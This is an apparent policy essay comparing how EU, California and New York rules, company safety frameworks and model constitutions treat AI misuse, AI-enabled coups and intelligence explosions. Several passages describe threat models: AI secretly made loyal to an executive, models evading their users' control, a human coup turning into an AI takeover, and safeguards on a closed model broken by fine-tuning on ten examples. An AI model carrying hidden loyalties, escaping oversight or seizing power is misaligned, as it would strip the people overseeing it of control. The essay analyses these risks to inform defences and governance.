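AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers this search for risks broader than what companies did before. The search's main weakness is that the company conducts it, so an executive plotting a coup would have some influence over whether the company listed coups as a risk. The AI Office provides a partial check, because signatories must give the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

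The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. These are sensible first topics, but they don't show how seriously companies look for risks beyond the compulsory four.

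The Code's list can grow without a new law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research. If the Office passes such findings to signatories or publishes them, signatories must take the relevant parts into account when they next compile their lists.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and to review their frameworks at least every 12 months. If AI research sped up sharply, an annual review could come too late. Much would then depend on a separate rule requiring an earlier review when a company has reasonable grounds to think its framework has become inadequate.

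The EU can ban AI systems as well as require assessments. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both appear in the Code in the same sentence as concentration of power. Lawmakers could write those bans because they were able to describe the forbidden output precisely. A model's help with a coup would be much harder to describe, since most of it would be ordinary planning, coding and engineering.

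### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and report serious incidents.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The developer's model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

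- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people is far fewer than the several million deaths in Chin's definition of catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, set the threshold at 100. Either threshold would include any attack that people would ordinarily call catastrophic, so the hazards the law covers depend more on its conditions about the model's conduct.

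The definition clearly covers a terrorist who uses a model's expert advice to release a deadly virus. It probably doesn't cover a hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because the hacker is providing human oversight. It would cover the same attack by a model working alone. The EU's Code doesn't require the model to act without human oversight, and it covers models that make sophisticated cyberattacks much easier for people to carry out.

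California's law also excludes information available in a similar form from other sources, which resembles the idea of uplift. The exclusion might not cover a model that guided a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, because that help goes beyond repeating published information.

Coups fit the law's definition badly. If a general orders a robot army to seize the capital and the robots kill 60 people, the coup falls outside the definition unless the robots use one of the listed weapons, because they act under human supervision and do what their user wants.

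The answer might change if the head of an AI company had secretly made the robots loyal to himself. If they then turned against the army using them, they would have evaded their user's control, and sixty deaths would be enough to qualify. A takeover without casualties or great damage would still not qualify, and neither would an elected leader's gradual removal of checks on power, since that is hardly a single incident.

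SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion would not cover an illegal coup by a president. But a company would have to assess the risk before anyone had settled what the law allows in a constitutional crisis.

The law doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, but it applies to models that companies use only internally. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This partly addresses Chan and colleagues' concern that a model could help build its successor months before its own release. The law doesn't require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving, the figures Chan and colleagues most wanted governments to have.

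The law has no catch-all category for hazards it does not list. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to add any new hazard on their own initiative.

### What New York changed

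New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm". *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

The original act came closer than California's to naming the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Developers had to describe how they would test whether someone could use their model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. They also could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

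The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of "catastrophic risk".

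The new definition lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, and companies now have a common definition for two large states. But the definitions and transparency requirements in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) no longer mention using one frontier model to create another, which was New York's only direct reference to AI building AI. The transparency requirements also no longer ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

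New York's law applies to developers that are people, companies or other nongovernmental organisations. It would not cover a government programme that trained its own model, such as Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus.

New York has a better way to update its list of hazards. From 2028, the state office that administers the law must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to any part of the law. The office could therefore propose adding coups or automated research, but legislators would have to agree.

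### What the companies track

A large developer that breaks its own published framework may now also be breaking California law. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model would reach the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It would reach "Critical" if it became a superhuman research scientist. It would also reach "Critical" if it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months, which is an unusually concrete description of the start of an intelligence explosion.

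The same revision included something like a residual category, a list of "research categories" such as long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. These could cause severe harm but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The list named specific hazards that OpenAI wanted to study further, so it would not help with a danger that nobody had thought of.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories at that time and said it would address it through rules on model behaviour and use. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework already covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the update also expanded its treatment of misaligned models. Between these two changes, the EU's Code made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, so when OpenAI signed the Code, it agreed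 to assess a hazard that its own framework had recently stopped tracking. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work corresponds to the Code.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the two chemical and biological weapons thresholds that the company tested Mythos 5 against. Its 2025 version also had thresholds for automated AI research and kept cyber operations under study without a formal threshold. The 2026 version extended the concern about AI research to any field in which very fast progress could upset the global balance of power, including weapons and AI itself. This links an intelligence explosion to the seizure of power more directly than the other frameworks do.

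None of these versions had a capability threshold for coups, though they did cover the abilities a plotter would need, such as hacking and weapons design. The frameworks mostly cover what a model can do, but the danger of a coup also depends on who controls the model and whether anyone else has one as good.

Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed *The Adolescence of Technology*, proposes a similar division for future laws. Independent testers would have to check powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Including automated research is a significant change from the earlier essay.

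He discusses the seizure of power separately in the essay, as a matter of civil liberties. He wants oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and limits on the government's ability to buy citizens' data in bulk. He also wants people facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These measures could make a coup harder, but none requires a company to test its models for secret loyalties.

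### Rules for how models behave

Coups are easier to find in documents that describe how models should respond to requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things the model must never do. One is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The list also covers mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

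For less extreme cases, the constitution tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts or elections, and is acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic asks. This resembles Forethought's reasoning that a model should be able to refuse as a soldier can.

This covers both company leaders and governments. However, the constitution applies to Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The people who control training could also change the document or train a model that ignores it. A rule in the constitution is therefore good protection against a customer who asks Claude for help with a coup, but much weaker protection against an executive with unrestricted access to the model's weights.

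The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had no equally direct rule about seizing power, but they did prohibit using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, persecution, or weakening people's participation in civic life. Those rules would affect a leader gradually dismantling a democracy more than an officer planning a sudden military coup. They rank above customers' instructions, but OpenAI can revise them.

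Usage policies offer less protection against a company's own leaders, because the company sets these policies for its customers, and a chief executive using the company's model is not a customer. Companies can also negotiate exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it would adjust some restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

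| Document | Catastrophic misuse | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence explosion | Residual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, both compulsory | Concentration of power, as an example to consider | Automated research, as a source of risk | Yes, a duty to search for other risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Weapons, and cyberattacks without human oversight | Only if the conduct fits another category | Not named | No |
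| New York's RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Not named; the 2025 text referred to creating another frontier model | No, but yearly reports can recommend changes |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Biological, chemical and cyber | No threshold | Two thresholds for self-improvement | Named hazards under study |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | No threshold | Thresholds for automated research | No separate category |
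| Anthropic's policy, 2025–2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | No threshold | Thresholds for automated research | Cyber operations under study in 2025 |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Absolute bans | Absolute ban on helping with extreme cases | Not a separate ban | General judgement about harm |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Bans on helping to create weapons | Bans on related acts, such as mass surveillance | Not a separate ban | General principles |

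### Reasons for leaving coups out

The legislative findings in the California and New York laws don't explain why the laws leave out coups. But companies and supporters of narrow rules have given reasons for keeping lists of hazards short, and some of those reasons apply to coups.

One reason is that a coup is hard to measure. OpenAI's 2025 criteria required a tracked risk to be measurable, so that evaluations could show how close a model was to causing severe harm. Testers can check whether a model finds software flaws, but they cannot tell from a test score whether a president will order an illegal attack. The audits Forethought recommends avoid this problem because an auditor can look for hidden loyalties without predicting a leader's intentions.

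Amodei also warns against fixed lists. In his experience with Anthropic's own policy, requirements that matter little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. He adds that a company can revise a voluntary policy much more easily than legislators can revise a law. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests for coups into law today. It also counts against a law that covers only four named risks, such as the one he proposes. The EU avoids some of the problem by combining a short compulsory list with an open-ended search for other risks, but this gives companies more room to decide what they find.

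Another possible defence of the omission is that other laws already cover coups. Overthrowing a government is a crime almost everywhere, and the United States has constitutional rights and limits on using the military at home. Amodei doubts that these protections would be enough against an automated army. Criminal law also works mainly by threatening punishment, which does little to deter someone who expects to control the courts.

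A regulator that could block a model because it might help someone seize power would have to judge which uses of power are illegitimate, and the regulator might report to a president who was planning a coup. Amodei wants any power to block models limited to his four risks, with protection against political favouritism. These political problems are a reason to keep governments from blocking models over coup risks, but a much weaker reason not to require audits for secret loyalties, because an independent auditor could publish its findings without any power to stop a release.

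## How the hazards differ, overlap and feed one another

An AI company can guard against terrorists misusing its models, but not reliably against a coup by its own chief executive. An intelligence explosion would result from the company's ordinary work. The three hazards also differ in who would benefit and whether people could recover.

| | Catastrophic misuse | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence explosion |
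|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Lone attackers, terrorist groups or states | A head of state, military officer or head of an AI project | AI companies and the governments that back them |
| Intent | To kill or destroy | To take power, with or without deaths | To build better AI; nobody has to want harm |
| People needed | Possibly one, more easily a skilled team | One or a few, if AI does the work of soldiers and officials | A few leaders to approve it, and fewer researchers as automation advances |
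| Who gains | Usually nobody except the attacker's cause | The new ruler and perhaps some allies | The leading company or country, possibly everyone |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but survivors can often rebuild | Could last for generations if loyal AI replaces everyone who might rebel | People can slow it while they still control it, but can't undo discoveries |
| Who could prevent it | AI developers, DNA suppliers, police, health agencies | Courts, legislatures, auditors, rival suppliers, soldiers | AI companies and governments, mostly by acting together |

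An intelligence explosion differs most from the other two hazards because many people with good motives will work to bring it about. It could help cure diseases as well as make the owners of the AI rich.

### Seven questions about each risk

Chin compares risks more systematically, by describing each one along seven dimensions:

- *Intent*: whether someone means to cause the harm.
- *Competency*: whether the model succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
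- *Entity*: whether the harm comes from humans, AI or a combination.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent causes the harm or several agents cause it by interacting.
- *Linearity*: whether one step leads to the next, or feedback loops and small failures combine unpredictably.
- *Reach*: whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to outsiders.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political unrest.

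Each answer points to a group of defences. If the harm is intentional, a company can check who its customers are. If it comes from a model's abilities, the company can test for those abilities. Feedback loops require methods that analyse the whole system, because checking each part separately would miss them. Someone who identifies a new risk can therefore use its profile to find likely defences before anyone has studied it in detail.

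Chin applies the method to six risks. Chin includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because AI companies already test for the relevant abilities. The other three, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and international conflict, add different profiles. Chin classifies the risk from weapons of mass destruction as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. Cyberattacks have the same profile, except that the attacker could also be an AI system.

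Coups are not among the six. But Chin mentions that AI-enabled surveillance and control, which could support an authoritarian regime, is similar to weapons on the seven dimensions, though it arises very differently. The scheme therefore describes a plague and a dictatorship in much the same way. None of the dimensions covers how powerful the actor already is or who benefits, which are two of the main differences between a terrorist and a president planning a coup.

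Some of the labels are also debatable, and Chin accepts that choosing them is subjective. "Internalised" seems the wrong label for the reach of an engineered disease, which would infect people who had nothing to do with the attack. Sudden loss of control is labelled linear, even though Chin's version can begin with AI improving itself, which is a feedback loop.

The second half of the method, *risk pathway modelling*, involves drawing a flowchart from hazard to harm and marking where people could intervene. In Chin's biological example, a developer releases a tool for designing organisms, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. *Upstream* defences, near the start of the chart, limit what the tool can do, while *downstream* defences make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

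The same method applied to a coup gives a chart with few downstream defences. The hazard would be AI that can command military machines, the event would be the machines obeying an illegal order, and the consequence would be the end of self-government. Health agencies can still develop a vaccine after a pathogen escapes, but after a successful coup the plotter may control the courts and police that would normally respond, so most of the protection has to come earlier.

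### Whether an intelligence explosion is a hazard or an amplifier

Chin's chart for sudden loss of control starts with a superintelligent AI system, so any intelligence explosion happens before the chart begins and produces its starting hazard. An explosion could also produce the starting hazards for other charts, such as a model that can design pathogens or one that can run an army. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* adds that automated AI research might make many dangerous abilities appear at around the same time.

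Bengio and colleagues define a hazard broadly, as any event with the potential to cause harm. An intelligence explosion clearly meets that definition, but so do a war, a recession and a new power station. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion should be classed with misuse and coups.

A better test is whether each hazard would be a catastrophe if it had no further consequences. A pandemic that kills ten million people would be, and so would a coup that ends a democracy. But an intelligence explosion could happen in which AI systems stay obedient, nobody uses them to kill or seize power, and society adapts to the new technology. People might regret how little say they had in it, but most would probably not call it a catastrophe, so by this test the explosion is an amplifier of other hazards.

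The strongest reply is that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would itself be a harm. If AI systems were building successors that nobody understood, people would already have lost something important, even before anyone was hurt. That loss would be serious, but it is the beginning of a loss of control, which lists of AI risks already include. Listing it again as an intelligence explosion would count the same harm twice.

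The choice matters when someone adds up the risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion is 30% likely. Without one, the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 2% and the chance of a coup is 1%. With one, each is 10%. Suppose also that misuse and coups are independent in both cases.

| | With an explosion | Without an explosion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
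| Coup | 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| At least one of them | 19% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Both | 1% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

With an intelligence explosion, the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Without an explosion, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. Weighting these by 30% and 70% gives an overall chance of about 7.8%.

If an intelligence explosion matters only because it makes misuse catastrophes and coups more likely, the total risk is 7.8%. If the explosion counts as a third harm, the chance of at least one of the three is about 32%, but most of that consists of explosions that lead to neither a misuse catastrophe nor a coup. Adding the explosion's own 30% to the 7.8% gives about 38%, which is too high even if every explosion is harmful, because it counts an explosion followed by a coup twice.

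An amplifier can matter as much as the hazards it amplifies. In this example, preventing the intelligence explosion would cut the risk from 7.8% to 3%, while eliminating misuse would cut it to 3.7%, which is the risk of a coup.

An intelligence explosion could also reduce some risks. If faster research improved vaccines and security enough to cut the chance of misuse during an explosion to 1%, the overall figure would fall to about 5.4%. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and Chin's paper assigns no probabilities to its pathways.

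The other hazards could also make an intelligence explosion happen sooner. After a biological attack, a government might take over the leading AI companies and combine them into a single well-funded project, which might then automate AI research sooner. A ruler who had seized power might also order faster AI research to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and nobody would be in a position to object.

### A plotter with a weapon of mass destruction

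Some events would be both misuse and a coup. Suppose an army commander has an AI system design a virus, releases it in the capital, and uses the emergency to suspend parliament. The commander has deliberately caused mass death with AI and illegitimately seized a state. An estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe should count this event once, but people planning defences should consider it under both headings, because either a filter on biological advice or a limit on emergency powers might have stopped it.

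A threat to release a virus is harder to classify. If a commander showed that the virus existed and the government surrendered, the coup would succeed without mass death. The plot would still depend on the ability to make the virus, which biological safeguards are meant to restrict. Those safeguards therefore protect against some coups, although an executive with an unfiltered model could get around them.

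A coup could also come before a mass killing. A ruler who already controlled the state might use its laboratories and drones to exterminate a minority, and the coup would have removed the people who could have refused to take part.

Writers also use "misuse" to mean different things. In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper about competition between countries, "catastrophic misuse" means using obedient AI to dominate the world, which is closer to a coup than to bioterrorism. Two writers who both rank "misuse" as the gravest danger may therefore have different perpetrators in mind.

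### Who is in charge after a coup

A coup differs from an AI takeover in who ends up in control, which outsiders may be unable to see. Forethought points out that plotters whose AI is secretly misaligned might succeed for a time and then lose power to it, so a human coup could become an AI takeover with no battle or announcement.

One practical test of a ruler's control is whether they could still replace the AI. A dictator who can shut down one system and install another from a different supplier has real control. If every adviser, guard and technician is a copy of the same system, the dictator can order its replacement, but only that system could carry out the order. If the dictator's policies were compatible with the system's goals, it might never need to refuse an order, so even the dictator might not know whether it could be replaced.

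Whether humans or an AI seized power may hardly matter at first to the government that lost it. Chin's historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover is a human coup, the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in September 1973. Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him. Chin draws the comparison because a powerful group planned in secret and then quickly took control from an established system.

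Whether a human or an AI system takes power matters more after the takeover. Chile's military dictatorship ended after 17 years. A human ruler needs food and breathable air, grows old, and may have relatives and allies who want different things. An AI system might have none of these weaknesses, so its rule might not end in the ways dictatorships usually do. The same might be true of a human ruler with loyal AI, although that ruler would have a reason to keep the planet habitable for people.

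### The trade-off over access

Restricting a model to a few users makes misuse less likely but gives those users abilities that nobody else can match. Publishing the model's weights reduces that advantage but makes misuse more likely, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Forethought warns that having no users at all solves the problem only if nobody can get around the guardrails. Otherwise, one insider could gain sole access, which is the worst arrangement for the risk of a coup.

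A simple model with invented numbers shows why an intermediate number of users could be safest. Suppose each person with full access has a one in a million chance of using it for mass murder, and the chance of a coup is 10% divided by the number of independent people with access. With one user, the chance of a coup is 10%. With a million users, the chance of at least one mass murder is 63%. With 300 users, each risk is about 0.03%. But this calculation holds only if the users are independent. If all 300 work for the same executive and can lose their access for disobeying, they may offer little more protection than one person.

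In 2026 the US government intervened in this choice. Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to selected partners, and in June it released Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model with extra filters. Three days later, after Amazon reported a way around the filters, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models completely. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted almost three weeks.

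The following month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official said the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished copy of CNBC's report. Whichever account is right, rules meant to stop hackers can also give officials power over companies and their customers. The Stimson Center notes that the restrictions followed a public dispute over the military's use of Claude, which raised concerns that the government was punishing Anthropic.

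Outside testers face the same problem, because a tester who needs a government's permission is poorly placed to warn that the same government is planning a coup. After reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A minister conceded that no one who relies on another country's technology can assume permanent access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

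Restrictions on access also become less effective over time. A Just Security analysis of Mythos argues that limiting its release gives only temporary protection, and reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access through a supplier. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that openly published models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. That lead is short at the present pace, but during an intelligence explosion it would amount to years of progress. A reasonable temporary restriction could then give someone plotting a coup the exclusive access they need.

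### Ways to ease the trade-off

Several proposals try to avoid choosing between closed and open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let anyone use deliberately limited systems anonymously, require registration for stronger ones, and restrict frontier models to approved organisations and purposes. This leaves harmless uses alone, but an official with the power to approve organisations could exclude anyone likely to expose a coup plot.

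Forethought's version sets access separately for each AI ability. Under its rule for AI that can do AI research, employees and auditors should all have access, so that no executive can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for anyone else to detect. This is a good compromise, since it spreads a defensive ability among people who already work on the models and gives the public nothing that would help a terrorist.

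Another approach is to delay open release without ruling it out. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. In return, the companies would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to release, and the institute admits that this range of capability may be narrow.

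Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unmonitored copies. He also doubts that closed models are as safe as they look. He cites an experiment in which researchers broke a closed model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by retraining it on as few as ten examples through a service its developer sold.

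Gomes would distribute model weights widely and put the checks in the computer chips, which could verify what they were running. He acknowledges that older chips can't do this. Such a system could also give whoever ran it a veto over everyone's AI, which would be very useful to someone plotting a coup, so the plan depends on his proposed international body, similar to the nuclear inspectorate.

The Stimson Center favors putting less effort into restricting models and more into repairing the systems that attackers would target. Repairs protect those systems no matter who has the model, so they reduce misuse without creating a monopoly. This works best for software, where a company can send one fix to every user, so biology may need tighter restrictions for longer.

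Strong internal security helps against both AI-enabled coups and catastrophic misuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes it as a promising way to stop people training AI to serve themselves, and it also makes model weights harder for a terrorist group to steal. Security doesn't settle how many people should have legitimate access, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, finds that the dispute over openness still lacks technical answers.

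### Several risks as an argument against racing

Competition affects all of these hazards, because a country that fears losing will restrict, automate and deploy AI sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing believe the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate the world. The possibility of an intelligence explosion strengthens that belief, because a small lead might quickly become a large one.

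The paper replies that AGI would bring at least five catastrophic risks. Misaligned AI could take over. A person or group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Repeated disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. Competition could also lead people to gradually hand power to AI systems that each followed instructions.

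Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that successful alignment research would remove only the risk of misalignment, though many supporters of racing hope it will make the race safe. Addressing the other risks also requires laws, treaties and political trust, and a race leaves less time to develop them.

They call the five risks "independent", and the strength of the argument depends partly on what that means. If each risk had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if they were statistically independent, but only 5% if all five always happened together.

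The risks are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because a race or an intelligence explosion would raise several of them at once. In the earlier example, misuse and coups were independent of each other both when an explosion had happened and when it hadn't. Over all cases, though, they occurred together about twice as often as two unrelated events with the same probabilities would. The chance of at least one occurring was almost the same as for unrelated events.

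Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly make a weaker claim, that the five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk has little reason to reject the rest. They also suggest that some risks may be negatively related, since learning that AI will reliably obey could make its misuse more likely. That would help their argument, because if each risk's own probability stays the same, at least one catastrophe is more likely when the risks rarely occur together. If the five 5% risks could never coincide, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 25%.

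World domination and preventive war both depend on AGI giving its owner a decisive advantage, or on people believing that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI would get that advantage, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage its data centres. If they are right, domination is less likely and there is less to gain from racing, but a war could still start because people wrongly believed the advantage was real.

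Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own table of payoffs limits their argument, because racing is still the better choice for each country whatever the other does. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 points if both race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the risks. A country therefore gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

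Adding risks therefore makes a race worse, but it gives neither country a reason to stop alone unless the expected result of a race is worse than losing. The paper raises that possibility in a note. If it is true, holding back is the better response even to a rival that races. Otherwise, the paper's main conclusion depends on its claim that countries can influence each other through cooperation and deterrence. The existence of several risks is therefore a stronger argument for negotiating than for slowing down unilaterally.

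### Fewer categories or separate ones

The best case for merging the categories is that the hazards share causes and defences. A model that can break into computers could help a terrorist, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system, so one test of hacking ability is relevant to all three hazards, and good security protects the model's weights from all three actors. A company that assigned a separate team to each hazard might repeat the same work. It might also miss a case that spans categories, such as a military commander who uses a virus to seize power, because each team thought the case belonged to another. Merging would also prevent people from double-counting risk by adding an amplifier, such as an intelligence explosion, to the harms it amplifies.

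The case for treating these risks separately is that a measure can reduce one while increasing another. Jim Mitre of RAND made this point in a June 2025 talk, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Mitre's earlier testimony to the US Senate, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), listed the sudden arrival of a decisive weapon separately from the danger of non-experts learning to build weapons. Both involve people using AI to cause harm, but keeping a weapon secret might protect against non-experts while giving one government an overwhelming advantage.

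According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposed single AI project run by the United States and its allies would probably have better security and higher safety standards than private companies, but would also reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Having fewer projects could make a coup easier, but a government that used a single heading such as "malicious use" could report the better security as progress without recording the greater risk of a coup.

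This is reason enough to keep misuse and coups apart, even though they share many tools. An intelligence explosion doesn't need to be counted separately when adding up harms, but any plan needs to address it separately, because slowing automated research takes different measures from screening DNA orders or auditing a model for secret loyalties.
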